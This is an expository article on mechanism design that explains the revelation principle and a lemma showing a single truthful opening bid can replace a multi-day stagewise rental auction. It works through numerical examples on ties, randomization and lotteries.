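# Replacing a Multi-Stage Truthful Mechanism with a Single Opening Bid

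## Mechanisms, types and the revelation principle

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A seller does not know what each buyer would pay, and a regulator does not know a firm's true costs. Asking them rarely helps, because they have a stake in how their answers are used. Auctions, tenders, price lists and most voting procedures are ways of coping with this problem. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for laying the field's foundations.

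Many such dealings stretch over days or years. The owner of a van rented out from Monday to Friday could set a new price every morning based on what the customer did the day before. The owner could also take one bid on Monday and use it to set the length of the rental and every payment. A single bid seems to give the owner less information, which raises the question of whether the owner gains anything by asking again each day.

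Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2025), in *Dynamic Rental Games with Stagewise Individual Rationality*, prove a lemma that if the customer already knows on Monday what a day with the van is worth, a single opening bid can replace any day-by-day negotiation in their rental model. Honest bidding is a best choice in the replacement, and the owner does at least as well on average. The proof adapts the revelation principle, an argument about fifty years old that is easiest to follow when everybody sends just one message.

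### A rental by the day

In the model of Berzack and colleagues, an owner can rent out an asset over a fixed number of days. A new customer arrives each day and wants the asset for as long as possible. The owner either agrees on a number of days and a payment for each day, or turns the customer away. Anyone who arrives while the asset is rented out leaves without it.

The owner here is the *designer*, the party who sets the rules. The customer is an *agent*, a participant who has private information and acts in its own interest. That private information is the agent's *type*, a single number *v* for what one day's use is worth to the customer. The designer does not know *v* but knows the probability distribution it comes from.

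A *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns agents' messages into allocations and payments. In the most general version of the rental, the designer announces each morning which bids are open to the agent and the price of each. The agent either picks a bid, pays, and has the asset for that day, or picks the bid that ends the deal. Tomorrow's prices can depend on today's bid, but the agent knows in advance how the designer will set them, and the designer sticks to that procedure. Economists call this ability to bind oneself *commitment*, and almost everything below depends on it.

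In a smaller example, one renter could use a van on two days. The price on day 1 is 4. The price on day 2 is 1 if the renter took the van on day 1, and 3 if not. A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies, for every value the renter might have, what to do on day 1 and what to do on day 2 after either choice. Whatever the strategy, the renter takes the van on both days, only on day 1, only on day 2, or on neither.

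| Day 1 | Day 2 | Total paid | Gain to a renter with value *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| rent | rent | 5 | 2*v* − 5 |
| rent | decline | 4 | *v* − 4 |
| decline | rent | 3 | *v* − 3 |
| decline | decline | 0 | 0 |

A renter who cares only about the total rents the van on both days if *v* is above 2.5 and on neither day if *v* is below 2.5. Renting on day 2 alone is better than renting on both days only if *v* is below 2, and at those values it loses money. At exactly 2.5 the renter is indifferent, and Berzack and colleagues follow the usual convention of breaking ties in the designer's favor.

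*Participation* requires that the agent be willing to deal. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) treats this as a limit on the seller, who cannot force anyone into an auction that leaves them worse off than staying out. When payments are spread over several days, the requirement can take two forms. Under *overall individual rationality*, the agent only requires that the final total not be negative. Under *stagewise individual rationality*, the agent refuses any deal that puts the running total below zero on any day. For example, a renter with *v* = 3.5 who rents on both days is down 0.5 after the first day and up 2 after the second. A stagewise renter would instead wait and rent only on day 2, for a gain of 0.5. This difference affects much of the rental model, but the revelation principle does not depend on it, and the agents in the rest of this section consider only the total.

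The *designer's reward* is whatever the designer wants to maximize. Suppose renters' values for a van are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and the half who value it most rent it. If average revenue per rental is 2.5, then average welfare, which is the van's value to those who rent it, is 3.75, and renters keep the remaining 1.25 as surplus. A rental firm would maximize revenue, while a public library lending out equipment might care about welfare or renters' surplus. Berzack and colleagues allow all three and some mixtures of them, and they subtract a cost for long rentals because an asset on loan is unavailable to the next renter.

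### What "truthful" means

In a *direct mechanism*, the messages are reports of types, so the renter reports a number as the value of a day. A direct mechanism is *truthful* if reporting one's real type is a best choice, which can mean different things when there are several agents. In the dominant-strategy sense, honesty is at least as good as any lie, whatever the other agents report. In the ex post sense, honesty is best whatever the others' types are, as long as they report them honestly. In the Bayesian sense, honesty is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are honest.

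The dominant-strategy sense is the most demanding, followed by the ex post sense and then the Bayesian sense. In a direct mechanism, the dominant-strategy and ex post senses differ only if one agent's information affects what the outcome is worth to another, as when a rival bidder knows that the painting is a copy. With a single agent and no randomness in the rules, all three are equivalent.

### The proof

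In a setting with any number of agents, agent *i* has type *t*ᵢ and sends a message, which can be a bid, a raised hand or anything else. A mechanism *g* turns the list of messages into an outcome, meaning who gets what and who pays what. Suppose agent *i* sends the message *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) when its type is *t*ᵢ, and these strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no type of any agent expects to do better with a different message while the others keep to their strategies.

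The designer now writes a second mechanism, *h*, and asks each agent for its type. The designer works out which message each reported type would have sent under the old rules and feeds those messages into *g*:

*h*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *g*(*s*₁(*t*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ)).

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of *h*. If agent *i* of type *t* reports another type *t*′ while everyone else reports honestly, *h* produces the outcome that *g* gives when agent *i* sends *s*ᵢ(*t*′) and the others send their usual messages. Agent *i* could have sent *s*ᵢ(*t*′) in *g*, but *s*ᵢ(*t*) was already its best message there, so it cannot gain by lying. Myerson explains that a bidder who gains by lying to the seller in the new game could have gained in the old one by "lying to himself".

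When every agent reports truthfully, *h* gives the same outcome as *g* for every combination of types. The designer's reward is therefore the same, whatever the designer values. Each agent's payoff is also the same, so any agent willing to take part in *g* is willing to take part in *h*.

The proof works because moving from *g* to *h* never gives an agent a new option. Any report agent *i* makes in *h* leads to a message that some type of agent *i* was already sending in *g*. The stronger senses of truthfulness carry over for the same reason. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) was the best message against anything the others might send, it is still the best against the messages the designer computes from their reports, so honesty in *h* is a dominant strategy.

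*h* does change how much the designer learns. A renter who reports a value of 3.5 tells the owner that a price of 3.4 would also have been acceptable. The proof assumes that the owner will not act on this information.

### Two bidders and one object

Ana and Ben bid for a single object in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each knows their own value for the object and regards the other's as a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

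Suppose Ben bids half his value. If Ana bids *b*, with *b* at most 0.5, she wins whenever Ben's value is below 2*b*, which happens with probability 2*b*. Her expected gain is 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. She has no reason to bid above 0.5, since 0.5 already wins for certain. So bidding half one's value is the best response to a bidder who does the same, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. The seller collects half of the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the expected revenue is 1/3.

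In the direct version, the seller asks both bidders for their values, gives the object to the one with the higher report and charges the winner half of that report. If Ana's value is 0.8, her options are as follows.

| Ana's report | The bid it stands for, and her price if she wins | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
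| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

In general, reporting *r* gives her an expected payoff of *r*(*v* − *r*/2), which is largest at *r* = *v*, so she does best to report her true value. The winner pays the same amount as before, so expected revenue is again 1/3.

The seller has to do the halving for bidders to report honestly. If the seller only renamed bids as "reports" and still charged them in full, an honest winner would pay exactly what the object was worth to them and gain nothing, so both bidders would go back to shading.

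The direct version is also truthful only in the Bayesian sense. If Ana knew that Ben's value was 0.2, she would report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1, instead of reporting honestly and paying 0.4. The factor of one half is correct only for two bidders with evenly spread values. With ten bidders, the equilibrium bid is nine tenths of one's value, so the direct version would have to charge nine tenths of the report. Because the seller does this calculation in place of the bidders, the seller has to know what the bidders believe about one another. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) points out this requirement for mechanisms of this type.

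A second-price auction would make truthful bidding a dominant strategy in this example without reducing the seller's expected revenue. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. Expected revenue is still 1/3, the average of the lower of the two values. Myerson shows that when types are independent, expected revenue depends only on who gets the object for each combination of values and on what a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain. Revenue is therefore the same in all three auctions, because each gives the object to whoever values it more and a bidder with value 0 gains nothing.

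### The menu view

With a single agent, we can also describe any mechanism without using equilibrium, as a *menu* of the outcomes the agent can reach through its behaviour. The agent picks its favourite entry. The table for the van was already a menu with four entries, and a renter who looks only at totals would only ever choose two of them.

However many rounds a procedure has, a buyer who knows their own value is choosing one item from a list. Work on selling to one buyer over many rounds, such as *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026), represents a sequence of posted prices as a tree. Each round is a fork, with refusal on the left and acceptance on the right. The buyer knows the whole tree beforehand and chooses the path from root to leaf that gives the highest total payoff. With ten rounds, the tree has 1,024 leaves to choose from.

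Economists call the general statement the *taxation principle*. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) states that a mechanism for one buyer is truthful if and only if there is a fixed menu of allocations and prices from which every type receives an entry it likes best. If a mechanism is truthful, the outcomes of all possible reports form such a menu, because each type likes its own outcome at least as well as any other. Conversely, if a mechanism gives each reported type its favourite entry from a fixed menu, a buyer who lies gets an entry from the same menu that it likes no better. Adding an entry with no items and a price of zero ensures that every type is willing to participate. The entries may be lotteries, as in *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019), where each entry gives the probabilities of receiving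 various items, together with a price.

With several agents, the others' types determine the menu each one faces. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) contains this version, for ex post equilibria. In the second-price auction, Ana's menu is the object at Ben's reported value, or nothing. Her own report selects from that menu but cannot change it. In the half-the-report auction, her report also changes the price. If Ben reports 0.2, Ana can get the object at any price from just over 0.1 up to 0.5. An agent who can get the same thing at several prices has a reason to lie once it knows which report gives the lowest price.

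The menu view suggests that a long negotiation with daily bids may be equivalent to a price list. But a renter who refuses temporary losses cares when payments are due, so a menu for such renters must list whole payment schedules, not only totals.

### Where the principle came from

The philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced the dominant-strategy version in 1973, in a paper on the manipulation of voting schemes. Dasgupta and colleagues gave it a general form in 1979. They start from an arbitrary "game form", pick one equilibrium for each combination of characteristics, and compose the two into a direct mechanism, as in the formula for *h* above. Myerson proved a version for agents with Bayesian beliefs, also in 1979, in work on bargaining. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the menu idea to Hammond in 1979 and its name to Guesnerie in 1981.

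Myerson's 1981 paper on auctions used the revelation principle to find, among all conceivable auctions, the one that earns a seller the most. An auction's rules can be arbitrarily elaborate, but the principle reduced the search to two functions of the reported values, one for each bidder's chance of getting the object and one for what each pays. The functions must leave bidders willing to take part and with no reason to lie. This simpler problem can be solved with calculus. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describe the gain as converting a game-theoretic problem into a decision-theoretic one.

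The 1979 paper also gives a caution that later users have sometimes skipped. Honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but Dasgupta and colleagues note that there may be other equilibria, with outcomes that the old mechanism never produced. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that designers can restrict themselves to truthful direct mechanisms without loss in every environment only if they judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The restriction can do harm because it drops messages, and a message that nobody sends in the good equilibrium may have ruled out a bad one. With one agent, there is no coordination problem, and the only remaining question is how the agent breaks ties.

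The proof also assumes that agent *i* knows *t*ᵢ when it reports, because the designer computes *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) from that report. Whitmeyer builds this into the model by having each agent observe its own type and then send a message. The assumption is natural in a sealed-bid auction but restrictive when the mechanism runs over several days. In the van example, with a price of 4 on day 1 and 1 on day 2, the second day might be worth 6 to the renter if a moving job goes ahead and nothing if the client cancels, and the renter might not learn which until the second morning. Under daily prices, the renter takes the van on day 2 only if the job goes ahead. A report made on day 1 can't include the client's decision, so unless the owner can observe the cancellation directly, no rule based on that report alone can reproduce the renter's choice. The revelation principle for several periods therefore has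 agents report again whenever they learn something. A renter for whom every day is worth the same known amount has nothing new to report on day 2.

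## Replacing daily bids with one opening bid

If a renter's value for the van never changes, a single bid on Monday can replace the daily bids. Berzack and colleagues prove this in Lemma B.2 of their 2025 paper, which extends the revelation argument from a single message to a negotiation of up to *n* days. The lemma covers one customer, to whom the designer can sell up to *n* days with the van. A *stagewise auction* is any set of rules for selling those days.

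### The statement

For every stagewise auction *A* there is another stagewise auction *A*′, for the same customer and the same number of days, such that:

1. the agent makes one bid at the start, and that bid determines how many days the agent gets and what it pays on each;
2. *A*′ is truthful, so bidding one's real value is a best choice;
3. E[*A*′] ≥ E[*A*].

E[*A*] is the designer's average net reward over all the values the agent might have, when every type plays *A* as well as it can. If an agent with value *v* ends up with *x* days at payments *p*₁, …, *p*ₓ, the designer's net reward is

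*g*(*v*, *p*₁) + … + *g*(*v*, *p*ₓ) − *c*(*x*).

Here *g*(*v*, *p*) is the designer's reward from one day's rental at price *p*, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of having the van away for *x* days. The reward is *g* = *p* for a designer who wants revenue, *g* = *v* for welfare, and *g* = *v* − *p* for renters' surplus. The argument works for all three because the reward depends only on the agent's value and on what the agent gets and pays. The two averages in the third claim differ only when *A* is randomized or an agent randomizes between bids it likes equally well.

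### The daily auction

The auction *A* can be any negotiation in which the designer announces new bids and prices each morning. On day *i*, the set of bids is *B*ᵢ, and the price map *p*ᵢ assigns each bid either a payment for that day or the end of the deal. Bids can be numbers or other labels, such as words on buttons.

Since *B*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ may depend on all the agent's earlier bids, a designer could reward a high bid on Monday with a cheap Thursday, or withdraw an offer that the agent passed over. (The designer may also choose the sets and maps at random, a case that Berzack and colleagues remove before they prove the lemma.)

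The number of ways such an auction can go grows quickly with its length. If a bidder can choose one of two priced bids or leave each morning, a 30-day rental can go in more than two billion ways.

This example lasts three days. The renter's value per day, *v*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, and the renter refuses any running loss. On day 1 the renter can leave, choose plan one for 3, or choose plan two for 6. Under plan one, the renter can stop on day 2 or keep the van for one final day at 5. Under plan two, days 2 and 3 cost 2 each, and the renter may leave on either morning.

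A renter can reach six outcomes through these rules.

| Payments | Gain at the end | Values that never run a loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | all |
| (3) | *v* − 3 | 3 and above |
| (3, 5) | 2*v* − 8 | 4 and above |
| (6) | *v* − 6 | 6 and above |
| (6, 2) | 2*v* − 8 | 6 and above |
| (6, 2, 2) | 3*v* − 10 | 6 and above |

The third column comes from the running average of the payments. After two days of (3, 5), the renter has paid an average of 4 a day, so a renter with a value of 3.5 would have paid more than the two days were worth. Under (6, 2, 2), the running average is highest on the first day, at 6.

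### Building the replacement

For each possible value, the designer works out how a renter with that value would play *A*. This is easiest to do by working backwards from the last decision. On day 2 of plan one, a renter pays 5 for another day if *v* is at least 5 and stops otherwise, so plan one is worth *v* − 3 to renters with values below 5 and 2*v* − 8 to the rest. Plan two is open only to renters with a value of 6 or more, who will pay 2 for each of the later days, so it is worth 3*v* − 10 to them. At *v* = 6, plan two is worth 8 and plan one is worth 4, and the gap widens as *v* rises.

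Next the designer plays out the best strategy for each value and records how many days the renter gets and what the renter pays on each day. The new auction, *A*′, keeps only this record. It asks the renter for a value on Monday morning, then gives the renter the number of days recorded for that value at the recorded prices.

In symbols, if *σ*(*v*) is the best strategy in *A* for a renter with value *v*, and *A*(*s*) is the list of daily payments that strategy *s* leads to, then

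*A*′(*b*) = *A*(*σ*(*b*)) for every bid *b*.

This is the formula for *h* in the one-message case, with a plan of daily bids replacing the single message. For the example, it gives the following.

| Bid on Monday | Payments | Share of renters | Contribution to average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | none | 3/8 | 0 |
| 3 to just under 5 | (3) | 2/8 | 0.75 |
| 5 to just under 6 | (3, 5) | 1/8 | 1.00 |
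| 6 to 8 | (6, 2, 2) | 2/8 | 2.50 |

If renters bid honestly, average revenue is 4.25 under both the single opening bid and the daily rules, because every renter pays the same amounts on the same days. The other rewards match for the same reason. In both auctions, the rentals are worth 7.625 to renters on average, and renters keep 3.375 of that after paying.

The designer did not use the distribution of values to build *A*′. The cut-offs at 3, 5 and 6 come from the prices and the renter's calculations, and they would be the same if most renters had values near 8. The distribution matters only for computing the averages. In the first-price auction, by contrast, the seller needed to know the bidders' beliefs.

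### Why honesty is a best choice

The argument is the same as for a single message. A renter with value *v* who bids *w* gets a schedule they could have reached in *A* through daily bids. Since *σ*(*v*) was their best strategy in *A*, that schedule is either no better than the one they get by honestly bidding *v* or one they would refuse.

The proof can also be stated in terms of menus. Let *M* be the set of schedules that a renter can reach in *A*, and *M*′ the set that *A*′ assigns. *M*′ is a subset of *M* because the designer copied every entry from *A*. It also contains each type's favourite entry from *M*, because the designer recorded that entry. The best a renter can do is therefore the same with *M*′ as with *M*, and it achieves this by telling the truth. In the example, *M* has six entries and *M*′ has four, because neither (6) nor (6, 2) is any type's favourite.

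The proof still holds when renters refuse running losses, because whether a renter can accept a schedule depends on the payments and the renter's value, not on the bids that led to it. One way to see this is to give a buyer a payoff of minus infinity for any outcome the buyer would refuse, as Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) do in *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*. A refused schedule is then a very bad one, and "favourite" has its ordinary meaning. Berzack and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the reduction also holds for renters who care only about the final total, although the designer would find different best strategies for them, and so a different *A*′.

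Here is what four renters in the example would gain from each possible bid.

| Real value | Bids below 3 | Bids 3 to 5 | Bids 5 to 6 | Bids 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0** | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 4 | 0 | **1** | 0 | refuses (would end at 2) |
| 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | **3** | refuses (would end at 6.5) |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | **11** |

The honest bid, in bold, is the best acceptable bid in each row. The renter with a value of 5.5 would end up 6.5 ahead by bidding 6, more than twice the gain from bidding honestly. But the first payment would leave that renter 0.5 behind on Monday night, so the rule against running losses excludes that bid. The daily rules excluded it for the same reason.

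Renters don't have to be forced into *A*′. They could always leave *A* on the first morning, so their best strategy in *A* is worth at least zero.

### One bid, several payments

In *A*′ the renter bids only once, on Monday morning, but may keep paying for days. A renter who bids 7 pays 6 on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday, as under plan two. The designer could not collect the full 10 in advance, because no renter in the example values a day at more than 8, so all of them would refuse.

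In other kinds of sale, too, the buyer can report just once even if the sale has many stages. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) studies a data company that sells facts about web users to an advertiser. The paper represents any negotiation as a tree in which, at each node, the buyer chooses a message, the seller chooses one, or money changes hands. Its version of the revelation principle lets the seller replace any such tree with one in which the buyer moves only at the root, by reporting its type. Below the root, the tree can be as deep as before, with payments and pieces of information in any order.

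A separate, stronger property is that one payment and one disclosure are enough. Babaioff and colleagues prove it for buyers who are bound to finish what they start, and also for buyers who can walk away if the buyer's information is independent of the seller's. It can fail when buyers can walk away and their information is correlated with the seller's. The seller may then earn more by releasing information in instalments and collecting money in between. A buyer who has already learned the facts has little reason to pay for them, so the reason for spreading out payments when selling information is different from a renter's dislike of being behind. *Selling Information Through Consulting* (2019) contains a similar lemma, in which the buyer reports its type and budget at the beginning and does nothing further, though money may still change hands over several rounds.

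With a longer schedule, it matters whether the renter can stop halfway. In the direct mechanisms of *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, the buyer reports once and can then drop out in any round. The seller therefore needs a mechanism in which honest reporting is a best choice and an honest buyer never prefers to leave.

*A*′ passes both tests if the renter could leave *A* every morning. A renter who quits *A*′ after two days has made the first two payments of some schedule in *M*, and could have done the same in *A* by making the bids that lead to that schedule and leaving on the third morning. The shortened schedule is therefore already in *M*, and the renter's own full schedule is at least as good as everything acceptable in *M*. In the example, a renter who bids 7 and quits after two days gets (6, 2), which is in the first table and which no renter wanted. If *A* had locked the renter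 in for three days, the designer would have to do the same in *A*′.

### What the construction relies on

For one opening bid to replace daily bids, the renter must know on Monday everything that will affect its later choices. In the rental model this is one number that stays the same, but it could change from day to day if the renter knew the changes in advance. A renter for whom Tuesday is worth twice as much as Monday could report two numbers, and the designer could work out the best strategy from those. The renter who was waiting to hear about a moving job had no such number to report on Monday. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) states more generally, by reasoning similar to that in a 1986 paper by Myerson, that when an agent's type persists, the designer of a mechanism that runs over many periods asks for only one report.

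The designer also has to be able to choose as a renter would, which means knowing how renters add up days and payments and whether they refuse running losses. If the designer in the example wrongly thought that renters look only at the total, plan two would seem best for everyone with a value above 3.5, and *A*′ would offer (3) to bids between 3 and 3.5 and (6, 2, 2) to all higher ones. Renters with values between 3.5 and 6 would refuse (6, 2, 2), shade their bids and take a single day at 3. Average revenue would drop from 4.25 to 3.625, and honest bidding would no longer be a best choice.

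A mechanism can sometimes use the distribution of a buyer characteristic instead of asking each buyer for it. *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (2022) considers buyers who differ in what they would pay and in how long they can wait for a better price. One of its proofs uses a mechanism that asks only for the buyer's value, draws a waiting time at random, and plays the best response to the seller's prices for a buyer with that value and waiting time. Reporting the true value is a dominant strategy, but the proof requires values and waiting times to be independent.

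The replacement also works only if there is a best strategy. If a renter could have the van at any price above 1 but not at 1 itself, every winning bid would be worse than a slightly lower one, so the designer would have no best strategy to record. This problem never arises in auctions with finitely many possible bids.

Commitment matters more in *A*′ than in *A* because the designer learns more from the opening bid. Choosing plan two on Monday reveals only a value of at least 6, whereas a bid of 7 reveals a willingness to pay 21 for three days. The designer can reduce the temptation to raise later prices by asking for less information. All bids from 6 to 8 lead to the same schedule, so four buttons would work as well as a number. The designer must still keep the promise about Tuesday and Wednesday.

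Finally, the designer must not add anything to the menu. Suppose the owner, who had been turning away renters with values below 3, now gives bids in that range one day for 2. Renters with values between 2 and 3 gain from this, but renters with values from 3 up to 6 also do better by bidding below 3. A renter with a value of 5.5, for example, gains 3 from an honest bid and 3.5 from a bid below 3. Only renters with values of 6 or more still bid honestly for (6, 2, 2), and average revenue falls to 3.5. An extra entry can also help the designer, but the lemma guarantees neither outcome, because renters in the original mechanism could not choose a schedule outside *A*.

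An addition can be harder to spot when the rules limit bids. Berzack and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that if a buyer cannot bid above some multiple of its value, asking for values instead of bids can let the buyer reach an outcome it could not reach before. This expands the buyer's menu even though the list of outcomes stays the same.

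## Why the designer's reward does not fall

In the three-day example, the daily auction *A* and the single-bid auction *A*′ earned the designer the same average reward. This always happens when the rules involve no chance and every type has one best strategy. The rewards match for each renter, so they match for any distribution of values and any reward function, even revenue with Tuesday's payment counted at half.

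The lemma only claims that the designer gets "at least as much" because some renters like two outcomes equally and some rules involve chance.

### Ties

An owner offers one day with the van for 4 to a renter who values it at exactly 4. The renter is indifferent and buys half the time, so the owner earns 2 on average. In the new auction, the owner must specify one outcome for a bid of 4. If that outcome is a purchase, an honest renter is no worse off and the owner earns 4.

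The outcome the owner should write down depends on the owner's goal. The purchase is worth 4 to an owner who wants revenue or welfare. An owner who cares about renters' surplus gets 0 from either outcome, and would rather not rent out the van if lending it costs 1. So one replacement suits every designer when there are no ties, but otherwise the choice may depend on the reward function.

The owner's gain also depends on how the renter breaks ties. A renter with a value of 4 can bid 3 in the new auction, get nothing and be just as well off. Berzack and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the renter breaks ties in the owner's favor. Under the same assumption, the renter would have bought every time in the old auction too, and the owner would have earned 4 under both sets of rules. The increase from 2 to 4 appears only if the renter always favors the owner in a tie under the new rules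 but not always under the old ones.

Honest bidding is still a best choice in *A*′, and each type gains what it gained before, without any assumption about ties. The designer does at least as well as before if indifferent renters bid honestly. If they don't, the owner may earn anything from 0 to 4 from the renter in this example.

How renters break ties matters less when values are spread continuously. In the model of Berzack and colleagues, the reward depends on the total payment and not on its timing. If a renter likes two schedules of the same length equally, their total payments are equal, so the designer's reward is the same whichever one the renter takes. Two schedules of different lengths can tie at only one value. In the three-day example, only renters with values of exactly 3 or 5 are indifferent, and the probability of meeting one is zero. The probability of such a tie is also zero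 for any finite list of schedules.

With an infinite list of offers, renters across a range of values can be indifferent between two offers if they refuse running losses. Suppose that for every number *w* between 2.5 and 3, the owner offers two days for *w* and then 10 − 3*w*, and also offers three days for *w* and then 5 − *w* on each of the other two. A higher *w* means a lower total but a larger first payment, so each renter in this range picks the offers where *w* equals their own value. A renter with a value of 2.8 can pay 4.4 for two days or 7.2 for three, and gains 1.2 either way. Every renter with a value between 2.5 and 3 faces such a tie, and the owner's revenue depends on how they break it.

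An owner who wants revenue can also break ties by cutting every payment by 1%. The cut saves a renter more on an expensive schedule, so a renter who was indifferent between two schedules with different prices now strictly prefers the more expensive one. The cut never makes a renter who only looks at totals switch to a schedule that originally had a lower price. The owner therefore keeps at least 99% of the revenue they would get if every tie went their way. This bound does not carry over directly to renters who refuse running losses, because the discount lets some of them accept schedules that they had to refuse before.

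### Agents who randomize

The renter who buys half the time is playing a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random between several plans. All the plans in the mixture must give the agent the same gain, because otherwise the agent would do better by dropping the worse ones. The designer can therefore assign any of these plans without making the agent worse off, and the best one for the designer gives at least as much reward as the mixture does on average.

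For example, a renter in the three-day auction who values each day at 5 pays 3 to rent on Monday only and 8 to rent on Monday and Tuesday, gaining 2 either way. If the renter chooses between these options by tossing a coin, the owner's expected revenue is 5.5, while a single-bid auction that assigns both days brings in 8.

Berzack and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose the mixture earned the designer more than the plan the new auction assigns. Then some plan in the mixture is better for the designer than the assigned one. Since ties are broken in the designer's favor, the agent must like that plan less than the assigned one, and so would not have included it in the mixture.

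With several agents, one agent may take part partly because another randomizes. Suppose an organizer wants to hold a workshop with Ana and Ben in either a near hall or a far one. Everybody's preferences are known, and no money can change hands. Ana doesn't mind which hall is used. Ben gains 2 from the near hall, loses 1 from the far one, and has to agree to come before he knows which it will be. The organizer gets 6 from the far hall and nothing from the near one. If Ana picks each hall with probability one half, Ben expects to gain 0.5 and agrees to come, and the organizer expects 3.

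In a direct mechanism, Ana and Ben can each make only one report, because each has only one type. A rule that doesn't randomize therefore always picks the same hall. Ben refuses to come if it is the far hall, and the near hall is worth nothing to the organizer. To recover the reward of 3, the organizer would have to toss the coin that Ana used to toss.

Strausz (2003), in *Deterministic mechanisms and the revelation principle*, shows that the classical revelation principle fails for deterministic mechanisms. With one agent, a version of it still holds for payoffs, so the designer loses nothing by using a direct mechanism. With more than one agent, this version also fails, and the best deterministic mechanism may not be direct.

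Jarman and Meisner (2017), in *Deterministic Mechanisms, the Revelation Principle, and Ex-Post Constraints*, recover the result for several agents under two conditions. Each agent must have a dominant strategy, and every other requirement, such as willingness to take part, must hold whatever the other agents do. If a mixture is dominant, so is every bid in it, so the designer can choose the best combination of bids for each combination of types without changing anyone else's incentives. The workshop with Ana's coin toss does not meet these conditions, because Ben loses if the coin picks the far hall. The rental lemma avoids this problem because it has only one agent.

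### Random rules

Berzack and colleagues remove randomness from the owner's rules in Lemma B.1. They treat a randomized auction as a random draw from a collection of deterministic ones, so it earns the average of what those auctions earn. At least one of them must earn that average or more, and the designer can use that one instead.

Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to charge 4 or 6 for a day with the van. If renters' values are spread evenly between 0 and 8, a price of 4 earns 2 on average and a price of 6 earns 1.5. The coin toss therefore earns 1.75 on average, so the owner does better by always charging 4. The owner needs to know the distribution of values to choose the better price, because 6 would earn more if most renters had values near 8.

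In this example, renters see the price before they decide, and the argument can fail if they have to decide first. Suppose Monday costs 4, and anyone who rents on Monday must also rent on Tuesday, at a price of 2 or 6 that the owner draws on Tuesday morning. Renters know the two prices are equally likely, and they care only about totals. They expect to pay 8 for the two days, so they rent if their value per day is at least 4.

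| Tuesday's price | Who rents | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 6, drawn on Tuesday | values of 4 and above | 4 |
| always 2 | values of 3 and above | 3.75 |
| always 6 | values of 5 and above | 3.75 |

When the draw is 6, the owner collects 10 from half of all renters, an average of 5 per renter. Under the proof of Lemma B.1, the owner would keep this draw, since 5 is more than 4. But that average comes from renters who decided without knowing Tuesday's price. If they know on Monday that it will be 6, those with values between 4 and 5 stay away, and revenue falls to 3.75.

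The step is valid when the agent sees the full result of the draw before making any choice, for example when the owner randomly picks one of several complete price lists on Sunday night and posts it on Monday. The agent then behaves as if that list were the only one. In the two-day example, a fixed price of 4 on each day also earns 4, so the owner doesn't need to randomize, even though the proof doesn't work.

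### Selling lotteries

In the 2025 model, once the designer draws a day's prices, the price of each bid that day is fixed. Berzack and colleagues leave open whether the designer would gain from selling lotteries, such as a day that costs a set amount with some probability and is otherwise free. But a Tuesday price that the owner draws after a binding Monday decision is already a lottery to the renter.

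Berzack and colleagues (2026) show that, even when lotteries are allowed, a deterministic auction is best for a designer who wants revenue, welfare or a mixture of the two. This holds for renters who refuse running losses and for a wider class of limits on buyers.

Lotteries can help a designer who cares about buyers' surplus. The 2026 paper gives an example with one item and three buyers, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and who refuse any chance of a loss. If the buyers were willing to take risks, the seller could do no better than give the item to one of them at random for free, for an average surplus of 0.5. Because they refuse any chance of a loss, the seller can give it to the highest bidder, who usually pays nothing but occasionally pays the full bid. No buyer then bids above their own value, and the average surplus rises to 0.7.

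The same trick works with a single renter. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 8, the van is available for one day, and the owner wants to maximize renters' surplus minus the cost of lending, which is 4. At a fixed price *p*, the average net reward is −*p*(8 − *p*)/16, so the owner can't do better than 0. Now suppose the owner charges 4 with a probability of one tenth and nothing otherwise. Renters with values below 4 refuse, because they might have to pay more than the van is worth to them. The others have an average value of 6 and pay 0.4 on average, so the owner's average net reward is half of 6 − 0.4 − 4, or 0.8. Always charging 4 would give −1, and always lending the van for free would give 0. Lemma B.1 therefore does not extend to lotteries for this kind of designer.

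Strausz (2006), in *Deterministic versus stochastic mechanisms in principal-agent models*, finds that randomizing does not help if the best deterministic mechanism has no *bunching*, meaning it never treats different types alike. This condition can't hold for rentals by the day when values are continuous, because many different values must be assigned the same number of days.

### Other equilibria

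With several agents, a direct mechanism may have bad equilibria as well as the honest one. Whitmeyer shows that designers can always ignore the other equilibria only if they judge a mechanism by its best one, which rules out a wide range of other criteria.

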